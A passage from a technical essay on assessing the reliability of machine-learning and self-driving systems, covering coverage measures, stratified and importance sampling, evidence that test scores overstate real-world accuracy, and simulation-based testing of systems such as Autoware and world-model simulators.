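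Pairwise results also do not give a failure rate. A covering set gives each level of a factor a roughly equal share of the tests, so about a fifth of them might be in fog even if the car meets fog on three days a year. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that combinatorial methods ignore how often conditions occur, so their results are not valid as statements about accuracy in the intended domain. The objection is right about failure rates, but the methods are still useful for finding failures and gaps. NIST cites work by Gladisch and colleagues (2020), who used combinatorial coverage to identify which pictures a dataset lacked and what to collect next.

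Testers often reduce coverage to one number. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated driving tests, first calculates the share of levels that the tests have reached for each factor d, written Cov_d, and the share of selected pairs, Cov_pair. It then combines them as

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

where the weights w_d add up to one and α sets the balance between single levels and pairs. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and the car's behaviour. The number is convenient for comparing two test sets built on the same list. It means little on its own, since adding a factor to the list can lower it without any change to the tests, and a level counts as covered after one visit.

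### Whether driving has a meaningful measure of coverage

Besides the size of the list, Sifakis also objects that nobody has a useful coverage criterion for driving, one which ensures that more tests, and more varied ones, bring a corresponding increase in confidence. Tests would have to cover the fixed layouts, such as roundabouts and motorway slip roads, and for each layout the possible movements of everyone on it. The number of simulated miles does not measure this coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a popular driving simulator, contain two roundabouts in total, so a car on random routes will seldom meet one.

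Li and colleagues also checked whether passing a hard driving test implies passing easier ones, using eight openly available autopilots. In their scenarios, the car under test had to merge or cross in front of an approaching vehicle that had priority, and a stationary vehicle stood further along the tested car's route. Moving either vehicle further away makes the task easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe with the smaller gap is still safe with the larger one. An autopilot that passes with the approaching vehicle 40 metres away should therefore also pass at 60 metres.

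Five of the eight autopilots sometimes failed easier cases after passing harder ones. Apollo, one of the four built from separate modules, did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. The four that use a single learned model from camera to steering each did so in one or two types of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. LMDrive, a learned autopilot, merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, which should have made no difference. They also cite earlier tests involving compass direction, which hardly anyone would list as a driving condition. An autopilot passed a scenario, then failed it after the testers rotated the whole scene on the map.

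Failures were most frequent near the limit, where the gap was only just large enough to go first, and one autopilot failed this way in 71.5% of its tests at intersections with yield signs. A tester who concentrates on difficult cases will therefore still find many failures, but results on those cases do not justify skipping the easy ones.

Supporters of combinatorial testing can fairly reply that their method does not rely on this inference, because a covering set includes both easy and hard levels. NIST accepts that assurance for neural networks is unsolved and doubts that counting active neurons helps, but argues that input coverage may be the only available way to judge whether the tests are adequate. It cites a comparison by Klück and colleagues (2023), in which tests covering all three-way combinations found every type of fault in the driving systems studied, while random testing and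 automated search did not do so in every experiment. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) makes the modest claim that such methods "can add confidence".

Researchers also disagree about whether coverage predicts anything. Earlier critics claimed that coverage of a neural network does not correlate with its error on natural inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports a correlation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That result shows the claim does not hold universally, but digits on a plain background are very different from traffic.

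Researchers who build test programmes from libraries of driving scenarios take a more pragmatic view. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) accepts that no single definition of coverage is best and that testers should fit the measure to its purpose. It also notes that much less research has examined how well the recorded driving data behind a library cover real traffic than how well tests cover the library's scenarios. If a library contains no roundabouts, tests that cover every scenario in it will still miss them. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists meaningful coverage among the open problems of scenario-based testing.

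Sifakis wants a coverage measure that would justify confidence in a car's safety, and no count of combinations can provide that. NIST offers a way to find combinations that nobody has tried, which an assessor needs in any case. A report that the tests covered 60% of pairs is useful mainly because it lists the untested pairs.

A test may cover a listed combination of conditions and still be worthless. Li and colleagues consider a car that merges without ever adjusting its speed. If it and the approaching vehicle travel at the same speed, and the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, they collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. With random spacing, the merging car will usually pass the test. Li and colleagues therefore want each test to require a reaction. Failures also need scrutiny, because many may be near-duplicates. Li and colleagues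 cite a test generator whose 330 scenarios produced 52 accidents, of which only four were really different.

### How much of each condition to collect

People who have to specify data for these systems find it difficult. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight came from five companies that work with machine learning in safety-critical systems, and two were academic researchers with industrial experience. They ranged from model developers to functional safety managers. The researchers sorted 117 statements about training data into themes and checked the themes with a group of 13 people from industry and academia.

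Six of the ten said that they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be, or criteria for when a collection was complete. One had been told to collect data in "varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Three blamed an unclear design domain, and five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance. One theme was that the design domain depended on the available data, whereas an assessor would want the domain decided first.

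Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the questions were more about training data than test data. But a tester faces the same question about darkness, and for test data it has a definite answer once the assessor knows the test's purpose.

If the purpose is to estimate the failure rate, the tester needs each condition's share of use, as with the wet and dry road signs. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 1% of pictures by day and 10% by night. On a test set that is 95% day, its error is

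0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

In use, 60% of its pictures are from the day, so its error is

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%

The same detector fails more than three times as often in use as it did in the test. The tester can calculate the error rate in use without taking new pictures, by measuring the error rates for day and night separately and weighting each by its share of the pictures in use.

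Statisticians call the groups strata, and a plan that fixes the number of cases from each one is stratified sampling. If W_h is a group's share of use, r_h its error rate and n_h the number of test cases from it, the estimate is Σ W_h r_h, and its variance is

Σ W_h² r_h (1 − r_h) / n_h

The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h √(r_h(1 − r_h)), so a group deserves more tests if it is common in use or if its results vary a lot. For the detector, with 1,000 pictures in total:

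| Plan | Day pictures | Night pictures | 95% margin around 4.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test set | 950 | 50 | ±3.3 points |
| Same shares as in use | 600 | 400 | ±1.3 points |
| Smallest variance | 332 | 668 | ±1.1 points |

So about two thirds of the pictures in this test set should be taken in darkness. The tester does not know the error rates beforehand but can estimate them well enough with a small pilot test. A tester who wants to make a separate claim about night driving may need more night pictures.

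Weighting cannot correct for a condition that the test set lacks. If the set has no pictures of fog, the detector's error in fog could be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose fog makes up 2% of use, and the other 98% divides between day and night as before. The overall error is then between 4.5% and 6.5%. An assessor might accept that range for an error rate of a few per cent. But the test could not support a claim of one failure in a million, because failures in the untested 2% of use could alone bring the failure rate to 2%.

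### Weighting individual cases

The same correction works without groups, using the earlier formula for the failure probability in use, θ = Σ p(x) f(x). If the test cases come from a distribution q(x) instead of p(x), the tester can estimate θ by giving each case the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

θ ≈ (1/n) Σ w(x_i) f(x_i)

Each test case counts in proportion to the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the test, so a case that is eight times as common in use counts eight times. Li and colleagues describe this ratio as the basis of importance sampling, in which testers of simulated driving choose a distribution of test cases that produces more failures.

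The formula works only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is, a requirement statisticians call the support condition. Strictly, q(x) may be zero where the system never fails, but nobody knows where that is. Fog does not meet the condition, because its weight would be 2% divided by zero.

If the condition holds only narrowly, a few cases can dominate the result. A common check is the effective sample size,

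n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the detector's original test set, each day picture has a weight of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and each night picture has a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8. The 1,000 pictures then have an effective size of about 279. If only five of them were night pictures, the effective size would be 31. These figures can overstate the test's precision because the formula ignores where the failures occur. Most of the detector's errors happen at night, where the weights are largest, so the original test set is only as precise as a random sample of about 150 pictures.

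Finding the weights is harder. Nobody knows p(x) for a single photograph, so in practice testers weight by the factors on their list. This assumes that the failure rate within each level is the same in the test as in use. If all the night pictures come from lit city streets but the cars are driven at night on country roads, the 10% figure is wrong, and so is the total calculated from it.

Even for the listed factors, a complete profile of ten factors with five levels each needs 9,765,624 separate probabilities. Describing each factor separately takes only 40, but combining them as if they were independent gives absurd results. If a quarter of driving takes place in summer and 4% in snow, independence implies that 1% takes place in snow in summer. Wiesbrock's method is to specify the frequencies of single factors, describe the important dependencies with simple functions (for instance, that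 summer is warmer than winter), and have an algorithm calculate a full set of probabilities consistent with both. The tester then draws test cases from the result. This makes the profile feasible to write and maintain. However, someone still has to find the right frequencies and think of the dependencies, and an error in either carries over into the estimated failure rate.

### How well test scores have predicted later performance

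Developers often skip the weighting and report the score on held-out data from their original collection. Several studies have compared such scores with results on new data.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did so under unusually favourable conditions. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. They took images from the same sources, matched the mix of categories and the search words within them, and gave people the original labelling instructions. They then tested a wide range of existing models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

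Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the old error L_S and the new error L_S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_D is the model's true error on the population behind the old test set, and L_D′ is its true error on the population behind the new one. The last part is sampling error in the new test, which could account for only about one point. The first part would be large if researchers had tuned their models to the old test set. In that case the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. That leaves the middle part, the difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet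 scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new pictures, so a slight difference in how people had selected the images probably caused most of the drop.

This result weakens the case for weighting by listed factors, because Recht and colleagues had already matched the factors that anyone would have listed. The old scores are still useful for choosing the better models, but a correct ranking is little help to an assessor who has to verify a stated failure rate.

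Rankings can also fail, because two models with the same held-out score may behave differently in use. The data do not determine which of many possible solutions training will find. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. For example, two versions of the pedestrian detector could score the same on a daylight test set while one makes three times as many errors as the other at night.

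Models used in hospitals can score lower in independent studies than in their developer's own tests. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually score such models by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found 0.65. The results varied greatly between hospital systems, and hardly any of that variation was due to chance. The same review found a much smaller gap for Epic's model of unplanned readmissions,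 which scored 0.70 in independent studies and 0.73 in Epic's own tests.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which each hospital adjusts to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, immediately after each had introduced it. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the study found 0.82 to 0.92, so by this measure Epic's tests had predicted performance well. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

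However, the score at which a hospital should raise an alarm differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more of its cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients within one hospital, so an assessor also needs to check the threshold that doctors will use.

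The study also shows how a condition can drop out of an evaluation. The hospitals followed Epic's advice and hid first-hour scores for patients who did not yet have a blood count, because these scores had proved unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The reported accuracy does not apply to them, although they are among the sickest on arrival.

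### Estimating accuracy in use from few labels

Inputs from real use are plentiful after release, or if records exist from a similar product, but the correct answers are missing. *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* (Guerriero, 2022) compares two ways to estimate accuracy from such data. People can label a small sample, or a program can predict which outputs are wrong.

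Labelling a random sample takes less work than one might expect, because the number of labels needed depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the size of the collection. To estimate an error rate near 4.6% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, people must label about 1,700 images, whether the system has processed a hundred thousand or a hundred million.

A tester can often reduce the number of labels needed by using information the system already reports, such as its confidence in each answer. Suppose the system reports low confidence on 10% of images and gets 30% of these wrong, but gets only 1% of the others wrong. Its overall error is 3.9%. A simple random sample needs about 1,440 labels for a margin of error of one percentage point. If the tester takes a third of the sample from the low-confidence group and weights the results, about 700 are enough. Guerriero's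 technique, DeepEST, similarly gives images the system is likely to get wrong a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this so that the accuracy estimate stays unbiased. It also gives developers more failures to study.

This method is robust to a poor guide. If the system's confidence turns out to be unrelated to its errors, the weights and the estimate are still correct, but the margin of error is wider. The method fails if the sample comes from only part of the system's use, for instance because the logs omit crashes, or if the labellers are wrong. It also needs many labels when failures are rare. By the rule of three, supporting a ceiling of one error in 10,000 still takes 30,000 labelled cases in which the system made no errors.

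Estimating accuracy without new labels requires an automatic way to detect wrong outputs. One method, differential testing, treats disagreement with other models as a sign of failure. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, warn that this method gets much worse when the training data do not represent operating conditions, because the models all learned from the same data and share its gaps. Their alternative, ICOS, also checks rules that experts write about the inputs. On twelve image classifiers, it was about as accurate as the methods they compared it with and more robust to changes in the mix of categories.

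An invented example shows how badly an automatic judge can mislead. Suppose that, in tests before release, the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the system's error rate is θ, the judge will flag a share a = 0.80θ + 0.05(1 − θ) of all answers, so the tester can calculate

θ = (a − 0.05) / 0.75

In the first month the judge flags 8.5% of answers, which gives an error rate of about 4.7%. Then the system moves to a new city, where its error rate rises to 10%, but the new errors are harder to detect and the judge flags only 40% of them. It now flags 0.40 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 8.5% of answers, the same share as before. The calculated error rate therefore stays at about 4.7%, although the true rate has more than doubled.

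The estimate fails when the tester most needs it, because a change in conditions that harms the system is likely to harm a judge built from the same data. Guerriero suggests running an automatic judge continuously and having people label a sample in each development cycle. Testers can also use the labels to correct the judge's 80% and 5% figures before they go out of date.

Both approaches need inputs from real use. An assessor deciding on a first release may have none, and labelling logs cannot show how a car responds to a child running into the road if the logs contain no such event.

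## Simulating conditions that cannot be collected

In a simulator, a tester can send a child in front of a self-driving car ten thousand times without hurting anyone. A tester looking for faults should pick situations in which the car is likely to fail, however unusual they are. Estimating how often the car will crash also requires knowing how common each situation is on real roads, so a run designed to find faults usually cannot provide a failure rate.

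### Searching for failures

The easiest place to get test situations is a scenario library. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses CommonRoad, an open framework with a large database of real and synthetic traffic scenarios. Each scenario contains a road network, the other traffic, and a driving task with a starting state and a goal. The car under test plans its path as the simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and afterwards a program checks the run for collisions and traffic violations. According to Li and colleagues, testers take such scenarios from recorded traffic, write rules that generate them, train models to produce them, or randomly alter existing ones.

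Testing every software version on the same scenario library helps catch faults that an update has brought back. But the library contains only situations that somebody recorded or thought of. Vehicles replayed from a recording also don't react to the tested car, so if it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it.

Search-based falsification looks for a counterexample to a requirement, such as "the car never touches another vehicle". The tester chooses a score that measures how close a run came to violating the requirement, for instance the smallest gap between the car and another vehicle, where a gap of zero is a failure. An algorithm runs a batch of scenarios, alters those with the smallest gaps, and runs them again. If a change shrinks the gap from 4 metres to 1, the algorithm makes its next changes to that altered scenario.

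Cavaleri and colleagues built a search of this type, called EVITA, for scenarios with several driverless cars. It starts with a population of scenarios, each listing the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations. It simulates these, ranks them on several scores, combines parts of the better ones (crossover), makes random changes (mutation), and repeats until it reaches its computing limit. Scenarios score better for having many different interactions between the cars and worse for having more cars. EVITA counts an interaction when a car clearly changes its planned path and something nearby probably explains the change. In one example, a driverless car avoided a vehicle that followed a fixed program. When a second driverless car replaced that vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two collided because each was reacting to the other, a failure that a library of programmed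 vehicles would have missed.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures one simulated step at a time. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each step, an algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a distance reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed, and the system under test responds. The algorithm receives a penalty for every disturbance, and the penalty is larger for improbable ones. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a much larger penalty, which grows with how far the system was from failing. Over thousands of runs, the algorithm learns to cause failures through the most probable disturbances it can find. Suppose that a car hits a pedestrian either after three small sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1%, or after one huge error with a probability of one in a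 billion. The three small errors together have a probability of one in a million, so the algorithm favors that failure, which engineers would also want to see first.

A search that rewards any collision may produce tests that are hard to interpret. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CrashDojo* that a vehicle braking ahead and a vehicle cutting in from the next lane can both lead to contact, but require different responses from the tested car. Their method uses the road layout and published accident types to choose in advance which vehicle will create the danger, by what manoeuvre and when. During the run, it adjusts that vehicle's path every half second in response to the tested car, but keeps the manoeuvre the same. They tried it on 200 recorded scenes with five driving planners, and compared it with an earlier generator, SAFE-SIM. In three of four groups of tests, the chosen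 vehicle hit the tested car at least as often as with SAFE-SIM. In all four, it hit bystanders and left the road less often, so more of the collisions came from the intended manoeuvre.

Li and colleagues argue that many methods of searching for crash scenarios ignore how hard a car can brake, and so count crashes that no car could have avoided as failures. *ScenePilot* (2026) instead looks for scenarios close to the limit of what is avoidable. It then replays them on other driving systems, which helps to show whether a failure is specific to one system or common to many.

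### Why a list of failures gives no rate

A search finds some of the situations for which f(x) is 1, but it usually doesn't estimate p(x), their probability in use, which is needed to calculate the failure probability θ = Σ p(x) f(x). Suppose that 40 of the first 1,000 scenarios in a search end in a crash, and 400 of the next 1,000 do, because the algorithm has learned which scenarios are likely to cause crashes. The car is no more dangerous than before, and we can't tell from either the 4% or the 40% whether it will crash weekly or once in a century.

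Knowing p(x) for every failure found would still give only a lower limit on θ, since the search may have missed others. Adaptive stress testing calculates a probability, but only for single sequences of disturbances, and a million slightly less likely sequences might together contribute more to θ than the most likely one. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper limit on θ unless the tester can show that it would have found the failures that exist.

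### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling applies the weights p(x)/q(x), already used for the day and night pictures, to a simulator that deliberately makes dangerous situations more common. Here q(x) is the probability with which the simulator produces situation x. The weights recover the true rate because multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves θ unchanged:

θ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

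The right-hand side is the expected value of the weighted result when the simulator draws situations from q. The mean of n weighted results is therefore right on average, but its precision depends heavily on q, because its variance is

(1/n) [Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − θ²]

The variance would be zero if the simulator produced only failures, in proportion to their frequency in use. Nobody can arrange that without already knowing all the failures, but it shows what to aim for. The variance can be enormous if q(x) is tiny for some situation in which the system fails, because p(x)²/q(x) can then be enormous.

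Suppose that a dangerous cut-in occurs once per million miles and that the car crashes in 1% of them. The crash rate from cut-ins is 10^-6 × 0.01, or 10^-8 per mile. Simulating ordinary traffic, a tester would need about 10 billion miles to see 100 such crashes. Now the tester makes cut-ins occur on 10% of simulated miles. Each of those miles gets a weight of 10^-6/0.1, or 10^-5. In 100,000 simulated miles there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is

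100 × 10^-5 / 100,000 = 10^-8 per mile

With 100 crashes, the 95% margin of error is about 20%. The tester gets the same precision as before with a hundred-thousandth of the mileage.

Now suppose the car has a second fault, which nobody suspects. When low sun reflects off wet tram rails, it sometimes swerves off the road, also at a rate of 10^-8 per mile. The true crash rate is therefore 2 × 10^-8 per mile. Only 90,000 of the simulated miles had no cut-in, so the expected number of swerves in them is 0.0009. More than 99.9% of such runs would contain none, and the tester would report 10^-8 per mile, plus or minus 20%, although the true rate is twice that and well outside the stated margin.

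The estimator is still right on average over thousands of runs, because rare, huge overestimates balance the common underestimates. About one run in 1,100 would include a swerve, which would carry a weight of about 1.1 and raise the estimate more than a thousandfold. A tester with one run almost certainly has an underestimate and cannot tell this from the data. By the rule of three, the 90,000 ordinary miles support an upper bound of about 3.3 × 10^-5 per mile on failures without a cut-in, which is over 3,000 times the reported rate.

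Running the simulation for longer is a poor remedy, since it would take about 100 million ordinary miles to produce the first swerve. Testing works better when the tester already suspects the fault. If a search or a road test reveals the problem with tram rails, the tester can find out how often cars meet wet rails in low sun, simulate those conditions more often than they occur, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. A search can therefore help identify which conditions to oversample, although it can't supply the failure rate.

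### Making whole traffic more dangerous

Real traffic is harder to weight than a single cut-in. Every vehicle chooses an action several times a second, so one simulated trip may contain thousands of choices. The weight of the whole trip is the product of the weights of all these choices:

w = Π P(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k))

Here s(k) is the traffic state at step k and u(k) denotes the surrounding vehicles' actions. If the tester alters many choices, the weights vary so widely that a few trips dominate the estimate.

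In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only a few vehicles at a few critical moments and leaving the rest of the traffic natural. All the unaltered choices then have a weight of one. In a highway simulation, this reduced the necessary mileage by several orders of magnitude. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose those moments. They removed the uneventful steps, which make up most driving, from the training data. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. They also ran the method on test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles.

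*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a procedure that outside assessors can use without access to the car's software. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, checks specified skills, much like a driving licence examination. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate over whole trips.

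For the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues first model ordinary traffic from recorded driving. The recordings contain too few crashes to model how people cause them, so the team adds human error. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. The team repeatedly adjusts how often different errors occur until the mix of crash types is close to that in the accident statistics.

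Then they make this traffic more dangerous. At every step, the program scores each possible action of each nearby vehicle:

criticality = (probability that a human driver takes the action) × (probability that it leads to a crash)

For example, if a neighbouring driver has a 1-in-10,000 chance of cutting in now, and a cut-in would cause a crash one time in ten, that action scores 10^-5. If the driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of braking suddenly, and that would cause a crash one time in a thousand, braking scores 10^-6. The program picks the vehicle with the highest total score and makes its critical actions more frequent. All other vehicles keep driving naturally.

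The program has to estimate the chance of a crash without knowing how the tested car will respond, so it uses a model of a human driver in the car's place. This choice affects which failures the test finds quickly. It should quickly find failures in cut-ins, which are dangerous for human drivers and probably for the car too. Wet tram rails trouble few human drivers, so the program would not classify them as a critical moment and would not change the traffic. Failures peculiar to the machine may therefore appear only as often as they would in ordinary simulated driving. Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, which is mathematically correct, but the estimate that missed the swerves was also unbiased.

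### What the tests found in Autoware

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, a widely used open-source driving system. They simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, in dry daytime conditions with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

Liu and colleagues chose 14 skills for the Behavioral Competency Test, covering crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. They turned each skill into a scenario with a few variables. A cut-in, for instance, has two variables, the distance between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds. To see which combinations occur, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset, and they calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each. They discarded cases that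 needed almost no braking and cases that needed harder braking than any recorded driver had managed. They graded the rest by comparing the braking needed with how hard human drivers braked. In a high-risk case, the car has to brake harder than about 99% of drivers did. They placed test cases across all the remaining grades, most densely in the high-risk one, for a total of 36 cut-in cases. The car drove each case three times and failed the skill if it collided in any run.

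Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It coped with cut-ins, followed the vehicle ahead, and responded correctly to traffic lights, to pedestrians at crosswalks, to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane. The eight failures ranged from occasional collisions to near-total inability:

| Failed skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
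| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

Hard cases make up far more of the test than of ordinary driving, so these percentages are not failure rates in use, but they do show engineers where to start. The test also records how cautiously the car drove. Autoware overreacted in 81% of cut-in runs, which counts against it because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

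A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Liu and colleagues assign a confidence level to a pass by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases they count as similar. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The assumption looks doubtful for learned autopilots, since some that Li and colleagues tested passed a hard case and then failed an easier one. Without this assumption, passing 36 cases shows that the car can handle those 36 and suggests that it can handle many others.

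In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove laps of a fixed route through the simulated town, with roundabouts and junctions with traffic lights. The traffic was different on each lap. After about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10^-3 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan's crash records was 3.00 × 10^-6 per mile, about a thousand times lower. The test included impacts at under 5 miles an hour, which people often don't report, so the comparison is not quite even. But even if human drivers had twice as many crashes as the records show, Autoware's crash rate would still be about 500 times higher.

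Testing the method on a car that crashes once every 332 miles provides little evidence of how well it would work on a good car. A tester could estimate that crash rate to within 20% from about 32,000 miles of unaltered traffic. Importance sampling is really needed for a car that crashes about as rarely as people do, because the same estimate would take about 32 million miles. Missing a type of failure could change the verdict on such a car, and Liu and colleagues have not published a result for one.

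The laps also exposed problems that the assessors had not known about. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid an entering vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a short list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, the car had right of way and didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light, because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive on. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, but the assessors found it without reading the manual, which still counts in the test's favour.

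In all these simulations, Autoware received the true positions of surrounding objects directly, bypassing the cameras and the software that recognises vehicles and pedestrians. The crash rate therefore measures Autoware's decisions given perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something.

Tests on the real track were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software was tested on two of the 14 skills: responding to another vehicle turning left, and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla used its own cameras, drove at about 20 miles an hour and passed all ten cases, five for each skill. Autoware had failed both skills in simulation, but these results can't be used to rank the two systems, because Autoware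 drove 99 cases for one skill and 33 for the other, three times each. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, ten passes could not rule out a failure rate of one in four.

In the track version of the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln MKZ equipped with Autoware drove several laps alone among virtual traffic generated by a computer. The car again received the positions of other vehicles directly. Its crashes resembled those in the simulation; in one, it hit a virtual vehicle that ran a red light. The laps used real brakes, steering and tyres, so they show that the procedure works with a physical car. Liu and colleagues present both track tests as demonstrations and did not calculate a crash rate from these laps.

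### Generating rare scenes with world models

Testing a car's cameras in simulation requires realistic images of things that the fleet may never have filmed. One common method reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from recorded drives. The images look convincing near the original route but get worse as the simulated car moves away from it, and the scene contains only what was there during the recording. A generative world model, which learns to predict how a scene will look next from recent images and the car's movements, can produce things that the cameras never recorded.

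*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, it can produce things that Waymo's cars have not met, such as a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data, which measure distance by laser, as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by giving the car different driving commands, moving other road users, altering the road layout, or describing the weather and time of day in words. The announcement shows many such scenes but includes no measurement of how well a car's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour on the road.

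*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how such a model is used in a test. The driving system chooses an action, and a separate program, AlpaSim, updates the positions of all the vehicles and sends the model a simple drawing of the lanes, with a box for every road user. The model turns the drawing into camera images, guided by a written description of the weather and its memory of earlier frames. The driving system uses these images to choose its next action. To add a rare animal, a tester edits it into the first image. At first this caused visual errors, because the drawing contained no box for the animal. NVIDIA's engineers then trained a version of the model with boxes randomly removed, and it learned to keep unboxed objects moving plausibly. However, a program that detects collisions by comparing boxes would not detect the car hitting one of these objects.

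Chinese carmakers are building similar simulators. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from XPeng, lets a tester change the traffic, the lights and the road markings in a recorded place while the buildings stay the same. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows a horse walking into city traffic, rocks rolling onto a mountain road, and a rear-end collision. Ordinary recordings contain few such events, so Xiaomi added crashes from conventional simulators and thousands of generated hazard videos to the training data.

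Most of the evidence that these scenes are useful for testing concerns rankings. Xiaomi's engineers ran six versions of their driving software in the generated world and report that the versions ranked in the same order as in tests with real vehicles, both for hazardous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and for braking too late (−0.84). They do not explain the minus signs, which would make sense if a high score was good in one test and bad in the other. With six versions, even the stronger correlation is imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.99 to −0.24.

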